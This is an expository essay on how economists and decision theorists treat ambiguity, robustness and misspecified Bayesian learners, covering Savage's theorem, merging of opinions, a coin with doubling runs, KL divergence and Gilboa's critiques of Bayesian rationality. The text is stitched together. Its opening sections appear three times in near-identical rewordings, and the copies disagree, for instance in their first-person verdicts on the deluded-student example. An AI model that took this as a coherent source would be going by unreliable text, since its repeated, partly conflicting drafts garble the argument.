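# Economists and decision theorists on ambiguity, robustness and misspecified learning agents

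## What the idealized Bayesian agent takes for granted

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Economists usually start from the idealized Bayesian agent, which holds a single probability distribution, its prior, over all the possibilities it considers. It updates that prior by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and it chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average utility of the option's possible outcomes.

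This account leaves open where the prior comes from, and what happens if none of the models it covers is true. Economists have developed three main responses. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) replaced the single prior with a set of priors and judged each option by its worst case. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, in their book "Robustness" (2008), kept one model but had the agent guard against errors in it. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo (2016) kept the Bayesian agent unchanged and worked out what it eventually believes and does when all its models are wrong. All three start from the theory that the American statistician Leonard Savage put into its standard form in 1954.

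### Savage's theorem

Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describes the framework in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state of the world specifies every fact that is relevant to the decision and unknown to the agent. A consequence is what the agent ends up with. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. For example, a bet on a horse race is an act, and the states are the possible results of the race.

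The agent ranks acts, and Savage's axioms restrict the ranking. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2008), in *Probability and Uncertainty in Economic Modeling*, count four that matter conceptually, plus three technical ones. First, the ranking is complete (the agent can compare any two acts) and transitive. Two further axioms separate tastes from beliefs. The last is the sure-thing principle, which they illustrate with trips as prizes. One bet pays a trip to Paris if Horse A wins, another pays a trip to London if Horse A wins, and both pay a trip to Philadelphia if it loses. Now replace Philadelphia with Montreal in both bets. An agent who preferred the Paris bet before must still prefer it, because the two bets still differ only if Horse A wins. (Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn experiments, which come up in the next section, target this axiom.)

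Savage proved that a ranking satisfies the axioms if and only if there is a probability p over states and a utility function u over consequences such that the agent ranks every act f by

∫ u(f) dp,

or, with finitely many states, by the sum of p(s) · u(f(s)). The probability is unique, and the utility is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Nobody has to put probabilities in at the start; they come out of the choices. So anyone who accepts the axioms as a standard for their own decisions has to act as if they held one prior. The theorem does very little to say which prior, though. A wildly mistaken one satisfies the axioms as well as a sensible one.

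### What learning promises

The usual hope is that a bad prior doesn't matter much, because data will correct it. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem behind this hope in 1962. Let Q be the process that generates the data, and let P be the agent's forecast of the data, averaged over its prior. Suppose that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q (Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P). Then, with Q-probability one, the agent's forecasts of the entire future converge to the true conditional probabilities in total variation, meaning that the largest difference between the two probabilities of any event goes to zero.

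A prior with positive weight on the truth always meets the condition. If P = εQ + (1 − ε)R, where Q is the truth and R is everything else the agent believes in, then P(A) = 0 implies Q(A) = 0, however small ε is. Learning theorists call this positive weight a grain of truth. The theorem also shows that the forecasts of two agents with different priors merge if the agents agree about what is possible, which is why the result is called "merging of opinions".

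QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* derives the result from the likelihood ratio Zₙ, which is the probability of the first n observations under Q divided by their probability under P. Under absolute continuity, this ratio converges to a finite limit, which is positive with Q-probability one. Once the ratio has nearly settled, new data barely change it, so the forecasts under Q and P must be nearly the same.

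Without absolute continuity, the disagreement can stay at its maximum of 1 forever. If one agent is certain that a coin is fair and another is certain that it lands heads two thirds of the time, no sequence of tosses will change either agent's mind. A smooth prior over a coin's bias also gives weight zero to any exact value, so Blackwell–Dubins does not cover a coin whose bias is exactly 0.65. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem covers that case, but convergence can be slow. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who initially gives heads a probability of 0.11 and an optimist who initially gives it 0.89. After 600 tosses of a coin with bias 0.65, the distance between their forecasts of the whole future falls from 0.99 to 0.23.

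### A coin that comes in runs

The failure that matters most here is subtler than certainty about a single bias. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* motivates infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents whose hypotheses are sets of distributions. The essay describes an agent who assumes that tosses are independent with some fixed bias and initially treats all biases as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability of heads on the next toss, after h heads in n tosses, is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

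If the coin in fact alternates strictly between heads and tails, the forecast converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best any fixed bias can do. The coin could instead land heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last.

| Run just finished | Tosses so far | Heads so far | Forecast of heads | Next run | Tosses in next run with forecast on the wrong side of 1/2 |
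|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 2 tails | 1 |
| 2 tails | 3 | 1 | 0.400 | 4 heads | 1 |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 0.667 | 8 tails | 3 |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 0.353 | 16 heads | 5 |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 0.667 | 32 tails | 11 |
| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 0.338 | 64 heads | 21 |
| 64 heads | 127 | 85 | 0.667 | 128 tails | 43 |
| 128 tails | 255 | 85 | 0.335 | 256 heads | 85 |

The agent's forecast probability of heads is exactly 2/3 after every run of heads, and after successive runs of tails it approaches 1/3 from above. The agent therefore favours heads most strongly just as a long run of tails begins, and tails most strongly just as a long run of heads begins. It favours the wrong outcome for about a third of each run, and each run is twice as long as the one before.

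The agent grows more confident throughout. After 127 tosses, its belief about the coin's bias centres on 0.667 with a standard deviation of 0.041. After 255 tosses, the belief centres on 0.335, eight of the earlier standard deviations away, and the standard deviation has fallen to 0.029. A statistician looking at this record would reject the assumption that the tosses are independent. The agent can't, because every hypothesis in its prior includes that assumption, and Bayes' rule only shifts probability among hypotheses already in the prior.

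### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Economists distinguish three situations an agent can face, using terms from Hansen and Marinacci (2016), *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes when the probabilities are given, as with a coin of known bias. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probability distribution in a set is the right one, assuming the set contains it, as with a coin whose fixed bias the agent does not know. Misspecification means that no model the agent considers is the true one, as with the coin with doubling runs. Learning theorists call this non-realizability.

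The word "true" needs care in a theory that derives probabilities from one person's choices. Formenti treats the distinction between ambiguity and misspecification as a difference in the agent's attitude to its own models. An agent facing ambiguity is willing to commit to the claim that enough evidence would concentrate its beliefs on one of the models, while an agent facing misspecification makes no such commitment but still uses them. This reading suits an agent who suspects its models are wrong. The Laplace forecaster has no such suspicion but is still misspecified, so both senses of misspecification are needed.

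Hansen and Marinacci also point out that an agent who knew exactly how its model was wrong would presumably fix it, while one who allows for every possible error may be unable to conclude anything useful about the decision.

Any theory of wrong models needs a measure of how wrong a model is. The usual one is the KL divergence, or relative entropy. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, define it, for a true distribution Q with density q and a model M with density m, as

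KL(Q‖M) = E_Q[log(q(Y)/m(Y))],

the average, over data that Q generates, of the log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the model. For a coin with true bias a and model bias b it comes to a·log(a/b) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). Take a fair coin and a model with bias 0.25:

0.5 · log(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.75) = 0.347 − 0.203 ≈ 0.144 nats

If a fair coin is modelled as having a bias of 0.25, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between truth and model is 0.144 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Each toss adds that amount, on average, to the log of the odds in favour of the truth. Over a hundred tosses the average total is 14.4, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 million to one. The divergence is zero only when model and truth coincide, and it is not symmetric, since a coin of bias 0.25 against a fair-coin model gives 0.131. Robert Berk proved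 in 1966 that, under suitable conditions, a misspecified Bayesian's beliefs settle on the models with the lowest divergence. The doubling runs violate those conditions because the frequency of heads never settles, so no bias stays the best fit.

### Coherence and rational belief

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) argue in *Rationality of Belief* that obeying Savage's axioms is neither sufficient nor necessary for rational belief. They are criticizing Bayesianism as economists practise it, where the state space is supposed to describe everything that could matter, including how the agent got its information. In their view, the Laplace forecaster's coherent choices don't settle whether it is rational, though a defender of Savage could cite that coherence to call the forecaster unlucky rather than irrational.

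To argue that satisfying the axioms isn't sufficient for rationality, they describe a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. He fails his exams. Because he gave probability zero to being anything less than brilliant, he concludes by Bayes' rule that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate him. He is deluded, yet he can satisfy every axiom throughout. I don't see a good answer to this within the axioms.

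## What the idealized Bayesian agent takes for granted

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Economists usually start from the idealized Bayesian agent, which holds a single probability distribution, its prior, over all the possibilities it considers. It updates that prior by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and it chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

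This account leaves open where the prior comes from, and what happens if none of the models it covers is true. Economists have developed three main responses. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) replaced the single prior with a set of priors and judged each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, in their book "Robustness" (2008), kept one model but had the agent guard against errors in it. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo (2016) kept the Bayesian agent and worked out what it ends up believing and doing when all its models are wrong. All three start from the same theory, which the American statistician Leonard Savage put into its standard form in 1954.

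### Savage's theorem

Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, sets out the framework in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state of the world specifies everything the agent does not know that bears on the decision. A consequence is what the agent ends up with. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. For example, a bet on a horse race is an act, and the states are the possible results.

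The agent ranks acts, and Savage's axioms restrict the ranking. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2008), in *Probability and Uncertainty in Economic Modeling*, count four that matter conceptually, plus three technical ones. One requires the ranking to be complete (the agent can compare any two acts) and transitive. Two more separate tastes from beliefs. The last is the sure-thing principle, which they illustrate with trips as prizes. One bet pays a trip to Paris if Horse A wins, another pays a trip to London if Horse A wins, and both pay a trip to Philadelphia if it loses. Now replace Philadelphia with Montreal in both bets. An agent who preferred the Paris bet before must still prefer it, because the two bets still differ only if Horse A wins. (Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn experiments, which come up in the next section, target this axiom.)

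Savage proved that a ranking satisfies the axioms if and only if there is a probability p over states and a utility function u over consequences such that the agent ranks every act f by

∫ u(f) dp,

or, with finitely many states, by the sum of p(s) · u(f(s)). The probability is unique, and the utility is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Nobody has to put probabilities in at the start; they come out of the choices. So anyone who accepts the axioms as a standard for their own decisions has to act as if they held one prior. The theorem gives almost no guidance on which prior, though. A wildly mistaken one satisfies the axioms as well as a sensible one.

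### What learning promises

The usual hope is that data will correct a bad prior. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem behind this hope in 1962. Let Q be the process that generates the data, and let P be the agent's overall forecast of the data, averaged over its prior. Suppose that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q (Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P). Then, with Q-probability one, the agent's forecasts of the entire future converge to the true conditional probabilities. They converge in total variation, meaning that the largest disagreement about any single event goes to zero.

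A prior that puts positive weight on the truth, which learning theorists call a grain of truth, always meets the condition. If P = εQ + (1 − ε)R, where Q is the truth and R combines the agent's other hypotheses, then P(A) = 0 implies Q(A) = 0 for any ε > 0. The theorem also covers two agents with different priors who agree about what is possible. Their forecasts merge, which is why the result is called "merging of opinions".

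QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with code, derives the result from the likelihood ratio Zₙ, which is the probability Q gives to the first n observations divided by the probability P gives to them. Under absolute continuity, this ratio converges to a finite limit, which is positive with Q-probability one. Once the ratio is close to its limit, new observations barely change it, so the forecasts of P and Q must be nearly the same.

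Without absolute continuity, the disagreement can stay at its maximum of 1 forever. If one agent is certain that a coin is fair and another is certain that it lands heads two thirds of the time, no sequence of tosses will change either agent's belief. A smooth prior over a coin's probability of heads gives zero weight to any exact value, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover a coin whose probability of heads is exactly 0.65. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem does, but convergence can be slow. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who starts by forecasting heads with probability 0.11 and an optimist who starts at 0.89. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65, the distance between their forecasts of all future tosses has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23.

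### A coin that comes in runs

An agent's prior can also exclude the truth when the agent isn't certain of any one bias. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes an agent who assumes that coin tosses are independent with some fixed bias, and who initially treats all biases as equally likely. The essay motivates infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents whose hypotheses are sets of distributions. For the agent it describes, Bayes' rule gives Laplace's rule of succession: after h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

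If the coin in fact alternates strictly between heads and tails, the forecast converges to 1/2. This misses the pattern, but no fixed bias can do better. The coin could instead land heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last.

| Run just finished | Tosses so far | Heads so far | Forecast of heads | Next run | Tosses in next run with forecast on the wrong side of 1/2 |
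|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 2 tails | 1 |
| 2 tails | 3 | 1 | 0.400 | 4 heads | 1 |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 0.667 | 8 tails | 3 |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 0.353 | 16 heads | 5 |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 0.667 | 32 tails | 11 |
| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 0.338 | 64 heads | 21 |
| 64 heads | 127 | 85 | 0.667 | 128 tails | 43 |
| 128 tails | 255 | 85 | 0.335 | 256 heads | 85 |

After every run of heads, the agent's forecast probability of heads is exactly 2/3. After every run of tails it is slightly above 1/3, and it gets closer to 1/3 each time. The agent therefore thinks heads most likely just as a long run of tails begins, and least likely just as a long run of heads begins. It considers the wrong outcome more likely for about the first third of each run, and each run is twice as long as the one before.

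The agent grows more confident throughout. After 127 tosses, its belief about the bias centres on 0.667 with a standard deviation of 0.041. After 255 tosses, it centres on 0.335, eight of the earlier standard deviations away, with a standard deviation of only 0.029. A statistician who saw this record would reject the assumption that the tosses are independent. The agent can't, because every hypothesis in its prior includes that assumption, and Bayes' rule only moves weight among hypotheses already in the prior.

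### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Economists distinguish these predicaments using terms that Formenti credits to Hansen and Marinacci's *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (2016). Risk is uncertainty about outcomes when the probabilities are given, as with a coin of known bias. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probability distribution in a set is the right one, assuming the set contains it, as when a coin has a fixed bias that the agent does not know. Misspecification is the case in which no model the agent considers is true, as with the coin with doubling runs. Learning theorists call this non-realizability.

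The word "true" needs some care in a theory that derives probabilities from one person's choices. Formenti interprets the distinction between ambiguity and misspecification as a difference in the agent's attitude to its own models. Under ambiguity, the agent is willing to commit to the claim that enough evidence would concentrate its beliefs on one of them, while under misspecification it keeps using the models without that commitment. This interpretation suits an agent who doubts its models, but the Laplace forecaster is misspecified without having any doubts.

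Hansen and Marinacci describe a practical problem for an agent that suspects its model is wrong. If it knew exactly how the model was wrong, it would presumably fix it, but if it allows for every possible error, it may have no useful guidance for its decision.

Any theory of wrong models needs a measure of how wrong a model is. The usual one is the KL divergence, or relative entropy. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, define it, for a true distribution Q with density q and a model M with density m, as

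KL(Q‖M) = E_Q[log(q(Y)/m(Y))],

the average, over data that Q generates, of the log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the model. For a coin with true bias a and model bias b it comes to a·log(a/b) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). Take a fair coin and a model with bias 0.25:

0.5 · log(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.75) = 0.347 − 0.203 ≈ 0.144 nats

If a fair coin is modelled as having a 0.25 chance of heads, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.144 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Each toss therefore adds 0.144 on average to the log of the odds in favour of the truth. Over a hundred tosses the average total is 14.4, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 million to one. The divergence is not symmetric, and is 0.131 nats if the coin has a 0.25 chance of heads and is modelled as fair. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under suitable conditions, a misspecified Bayesian's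 beliefs settle on the models with the lowest divergence. Runs of heads and tails that keep doubling in length violate those conditions, because the frequency of heads never settles and so no bias stays the best fit.

### Coherence and rational belief

In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) argue that obeying Savage's axioms is neither sufficient nor necessary for rational belief. On this view, the Laplace forecaster's perfectly coherent choices don't show that it is rational, although a defender of Savage could cite them to call it unlucky rather than irrational. They criticize Bayesianism as economists practise it, where the state space has to describe everything that could matter, including how the agent got its information.

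They argue that satisfying the axioms isn't sufficient for rationality, using the example of a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he concludes by Bayes' rule that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate him, because he gave probability zero to being anything less than brilliant. He is deluded, even though he can satisfy every axiom throughout.

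Gilboa and colleagues use Schmeidler's example of two coins to argue that rationality doesn't require Bayesian beliefs. The agent has tossed the first coin a thousand times and seen 500 heads. A stranger supplies the second, which the agent has never tossed. Symmetry leads a Bayesian to give heads probability 1/2 for both coins, though only the first figure rests on evidence. The example needs a qualification, because a Bayesian with a uniform prior over each coin's bias learns differently about the two: one more head moves the forecast for the first coin from 0.5 to 0.5005, while a single head moves the forecast for the second from 0.5 to 0.667. But this Bayesian still treats the coins as interchangeable for a one-off bet, and Gilboa and colleagues think a rational person may prefer the coin they know.

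A coin's two sides are similar enough to justify giving each a probability of 50%, but people who know something about war and peace have no such reason to consider them equally likely. Past frequencies don't settle the probability of war either, because past wars are not repetitions of one experiment. Even plentiful data doesn't always help. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) entered the details of a 70-year-old husband and wife, both smokers, into five online calculators of heart-disease risk. The estimates ranged from 25% to 53% for the husband and from 11% to 27% for the wife. The economists' version of the Bayesian agent also requires the state space to include all the agent's information, which leaves none on which to base the prior.

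Gilboa and colleagues also single out completeness. Transitivity and the sure-thing principle work as reasons because an agent can use them to infer one preference from others, whereas completeness only requires the agent to answer every comparison. The number of comparisons is also absurd. If a state has to specify what each available act would lead to, then three acts and three possible outcomes give 27 states and about 7.6 trillion conceivable acts, and the agent is supposed to rank them all to choose among three.

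The classic defence of the axioms is the Dutch book, in which someone with incoherent preferences will accept a series of trades that is certain to lose money. Gilboa and colleagues reply that a person who pays to trade back to their starting position has made the modelling error of mistaking a temporary holding for a final outcome, and would notice long before going broke. A better defence is that evolution might eliminate people who violate the axioms. They answer that selection requires many similar situations, which would supply enough data for a prior anyway.

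The student seems to me decisive only against a view that few Bayesians outside economics hold.

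## What the idealized Bayesian agent takes for granted

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Economists usually start from an idealized Bayesian agent, which holds a single probability distribution, its prior, over all the possibilities it considers. The agent updates its prior by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in and chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average utility of the option's possible outcomes.

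This account leaves open where the prior comes from, and what happens if none of the models it covers is true. Economists have developed three main responses. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) replaced the single prior with a set of priors and judged each option by its worst case across the set. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, in their book "Robustness" (2008), kept one model but had the agent guard against errors in it. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo (2016) kept the Bayesian agent and worked out what it ends up believing and doing when all its models are wrong. All three start from the same theory, which the American statistician Leonard Savage put into its standard form in 1954.

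### Savage's theorem

Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, sets out the framework with three ingredients. A state of the world specifies every fact that is relevant to the decision and unknown to the agent. A consequence is what the agent ends up with. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. For example, a bet on a horse race is an act, and the states are the possible results of the race.

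The agent ranks acts, and Savage's axioms restrict the ranking. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2008), in *Probability and Uncertainty in Economic Modeling*, count four that matter conceptually, plus three technical ones. One requires the ranking to be complete (the agent can compare any two acts) and transitive. Two more separate tastes from beliefs. The last is the sure-thing principle, which they illustrate with trips as prizes. One bet pays a trip to Paris if Horse A wins, another pays a trip to London if Horse A wins, and both pay a trip to Philadelphia if it loses. Now replace Philadelphia with Montreal in both bets. An agent who preferred the Paris bet before must still prefer it, because the two bets still differ only if Horse A wins. (Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn experiments, which come up in the next section, target this axiom.)

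Savage proved that a ranking satisfies the axioms if and only if there is a probability p over states and a utility function u over consequences such that the agent ranks every act f by

∫ u(f) dp,

or, with finitely many states, by the sum of p(s) · u(f(s)). The probability is unique, and the utility is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Nobody has to put probabilities in at the start; they come out of the choices. So anyone who accepts the axioms as a standard for their own decisions has to act as if they held one prior. The theorem gives almost no guidance on which prior, though. A wildly mistaken one satisfies the axioms as well as a sensible one.

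### What learning promises

The usual hope is that data will correct a bad prior. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem behind this hope in 1962. Let Q be the process that generates the data, and let P be the agent's forecast of the data, averaged over its prior. Suppose that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q (Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P). Then, with Q-probability one, the agent's forecasts of the entire future converge in total variation to the true conditional probabilities, meaning that the largest difference between the forecast and true probabilities of any event goes to zero.

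A prior always meets the condition if it puts positive weight on the truth, a property learning theorists call a "grain of truth". If P = εQ + (1 − ε)R, where R combines the agent's other hypotheses, then P(A) = 0 implies Q(A) = 0 for any ε > 0. The theorem also covers two agents who have different priors but agree on which events have probability zero. Their forecasts merge, which is why the result is called "merging of opinions".

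QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with code, derives the result from the likelihood ratio Zₙ, which is the probability of the first n observations under Q divided by their probability under P. Under absolute continuity, this ratio converges to a finite limit, which is positive with Q-probability one. Once the ratio has nearly settled, new data can barely change it, so the forecasts under Q and P must be nearly the same.

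Without absolute continuity, the disagreement can stay at its maximum of 1 forever. If one agent is certain that a coin is fair and another is certain that it lands heads two thirds of the time, no sequence of tosses changes either agent's view. Blackwell–Dubins also does not cover a coin whose bias is exactly 0.65 when the prior over the bias is smooth, because a smooth prior gives zero probability to any exact value. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem covers that case, but convergence can be slow. In a QuantEcon simulation, a sceptic initially gives heads a probability of 0.11 and an optimist gives it 0.89. After 600 tosses of a coin with bias 0.65, the distance between their forecasts of all future tosses has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23.

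### A coin that comes in runs

An agent can also rule out the truth without being certain of any one bias. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an essay that motivates infra-Bayesianism (a theory of learning agents whose hypotheses are sets of distributions), describes an agent that assumes coin tosses are independent with some fixed bias and initially treats all biases as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability of heads on the next toss, after h heads in n tosses, is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

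If the coin in fact alternates between heads and tails, the forecast converges to 1/2. This misses the pattern, but no fixed bias would forecast better. The coin might instead land heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last.

| Run just finished | Tosses so far | Heads so far | Forecast of heads | Next run | Tosses in next run with forecast on the wrong side of 1/2 |
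|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 2 tails | 1 |
| 2 tails | 3 | 1 | 0.400 | 4 heads | 1 |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 0.667 | 8 tails | 3 |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 0.353 | 16 heads | 5 |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 0.667 | 32 tails | 11 |
| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 0.338 | 64 heads | 21 |
| 64 heads | 127 | 85 | 0.667 | 128 tails | 43 |
| 128 tails | 255 | 85 | 0.335 | 256 heads | 85 |

The forecast is exactly 2/3 after every run of heads, and slightly above 1/3 after every run of tails, getting closer to 1/3 each time. The agent therefore leans most strongly towards heads just as a long run of tails begins, and most strongly towards tails just as a long run of heads begins. Each run is twice as long as the one before, and the forecast stays on the wrong side of 1/2 for about a third of it.

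The agent grows more confident throughout. After 127 tosses, its belief about the bias centres on 0.667 with a standard deviation of 0.041. After 255 tosses, it centres on 0.335, eight of the earlier standard deviations away, and the standard deviation has fallen to 0.029. A statistician would reject the assumption that the tosses are independent. The agent can't, because every hypothesis in its prior includes that assumption, and Bayes' rule only shifts probability among hypotheses already in the prior.

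### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Economists distinguish these situations using terms that Formenti credits to Hansen and Marinacci's *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (2016). Risk is uncertainty about outcomes when the agent knows the probabilities, as with a coin of known bias. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probability distribution in a set is the right one, assuming the set contains it, as when a coin has a fixed bias that the agent does not know. Misspecification means that no model the agent considers is the true one. The coin with doubling runs is an example. Learning theorists call this non-realizability.

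The word "true" needs some care in a theory that derives probabilities from one person's choices. Formenti reads the distinction between ambiguity and misspecification as one between two attitudes an agent can take to its own models. An agent facing ambiguity accepts that enough evidence would concentrate its beliefs on one of the models, while an agent facing misspecification uses the models without accepting this. This reading suits an agent who suspects its models are wrong, but it doesn't fit the Laplace forecaster, who is misspecified without suspecting it.

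Hansen and Marinacci point to a practical difficulty for an agent who suspects its model is wrong. If the agent knew exactly what the error was, it would presumably fix the model, but if it allows for every possible error, it may be unable to conclude anything useful about the decision.

Any theory of wrong models needs a measure of how wrong a model is. The usual one is the KL divergence, or relative entropy. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, define it, for a true distribution Q with density q and a model M with density m, as

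KL(Q‖M) = E_Q[log(q(Y)/m(Y))],

the average, over data that Q generates, of the log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the model. For a coin with true bias a and model bias b it comes to a·log(a/b) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). Take a fair coin and a model with bias 0.25:

0.5 · log(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.75) = 0.347 − 0.203 ≈ 0.144 nats

If a coin is fair but the model gives it a bias (probability of heads) of 0.25, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.144 nats, where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Each toss therefore adds 0.144 on average to the log of the odds in favour of the truth. Over a hundred tosses the average total is 14.4, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 million to one. The measure is not symmetric, and a coin of bias 0.25 against a fair-coin model gives 0.131. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under suitable conditions, a misspecified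 Bayesian's beliefs settle on the models with the lowest divergence from the truth. A sequence whose runs of heads and tails keep doubling in length violates those conditions, because the frequency of heads never settles and so no bias stays the best fit.

### Coherence and rational belief

In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) argue that obeying Savage's axioms is neither sufficient nor necessary for rational belief. They criticize Bayesianism as economists practise it, where the state space has to describe everything that could matter, including how the agent got its information. A defender of Savage could call the Laplace forecaster unlucky but not irrational because its choices are coherent, but on the paper's account coherence is not enough to make its beliefs rational.

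They argue that satisfying the axioms isn't sufficient for rationality, using the example of a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he concludes by Bayes' rule that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate him, because he gave probability zero to being anything less than brilliant. He is deluded, even though he can satisfy every axiom throughout.

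Against necessity, Gilboa and colleagues use Schmeidler's example of two coins. The agent has tossed the first coin a thousand times and seen 500 heads. A stranger supplies the second. Symmetry leads a Bayesian to give heads probability 1/2 in both cases, though the agent has evidence only about the first coin. But a Bayesian with a uniform prior over each coin's bias does treat the coins differently, though only when it learns. One more head moves the forecast for the first coin from 0.5 to 0.5005, while a single head moves the forecast for the second from 0.5 to 0.667. For a one-off bet, this Bayesian still treats the coins as interchangeable, and Gilboa and colleagues think a rational person may prefer the coin they know.

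A coin's two similar sides give a reason to assign each a probability of 50%, but war and peace have no such symmetry, and past wars are not repetitions of one experiment. Even plentiful data doesn't always settle a probability. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) entered the details of two 70-year-old smokers into five online calculators of heart-disease risk. The estimates ranged from 25% to 53% for John and from 11% to 27% for Lisa. And if the state space already includes all the agent's information, as the economists' version of Bayesianism requires, no information is left on which to base the prior.

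Gilboa and colleagues also single out completeness. Transitivity and the sure-thing principle can serve as reasons for a preference, because an agent can use them to infer one preference from others. Completeness only requires the agent to compare every pair of acts, and the number of pairs is absurdly large. If a state has to specify what each available act would lead to, then three acts and three possible outcomes give 27 states and about 7.6 trillion conceivable acts, all of which the agent has to rank in order to choose among the original three.

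The classic defence of the axioms is the Dutch book argument, that someone with incoherent preferences will accept a series of trades that loses money for certain. Gilboa and colleagues reply that a person who pays to trade back to where they started has made a modelling error, mistaking a temporary holding for a final outcome, and would notice long before going broke. Evolution might also weed out people who violate the axioms, but only across many similar situations, and those tend to supply enough data to form a prior anyway.

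The example of the deluded student is hard to answer, but it is mostly a problem for the economists' version of the doctrine, since Bayesians in other fields often require more of a prior than coherence. The claim about necessity depends on what "rational" means. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, proposes that a choice is irrational for someone if an analysis of it, with no new facts, would embarrass them. Many people still prefer known odds after hearing the sure-thing principle explained, so they are rational by this test. Gilboa admits that someone who cannot follow the explanation also passes.

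### Widening the prior

The natural Bayesian reply is to widen the prior to include doubling runs. This works very well when the agent knows what to add. Suppose the agent gives the doubling-run hypothesis a prior weight of one in a thousand and leaves the rest with the fixed biases. The new hypothesis predicts the first fifteen tosses with certainty, while the fixed biases together give that exact sequence a probability of 1 in 48,048. Those fifteen tosses raise the weight on doubling runs to 98%.

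The theory has trouble with possibilities the agent has not thought of. Savage himself wanted to confine it to "small worlds", decision problems whose states the agent has spelled out. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) notes that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory anywhere else. Savage may have been too cautious, but his view does not support widening the prior until it covers everything.

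Some limits also remain no matter how much effort is made. At most n hypotheses can each have a weight above 1/n, so a prior can give positive weight to only countably many hypotheses, but there are uncountably many infinite sequences of tosses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* adds a computational limit: an agent cannot work with a hypothesis more complex than itself, and the real world is more complex than any agent in it. A reader objected that learning doesn't always require simulation, since an agent might need only one well-chosen query to identify which of two intractable functions it faces. That is right, but it helps only if both functions are already among the agent's hypotheses.

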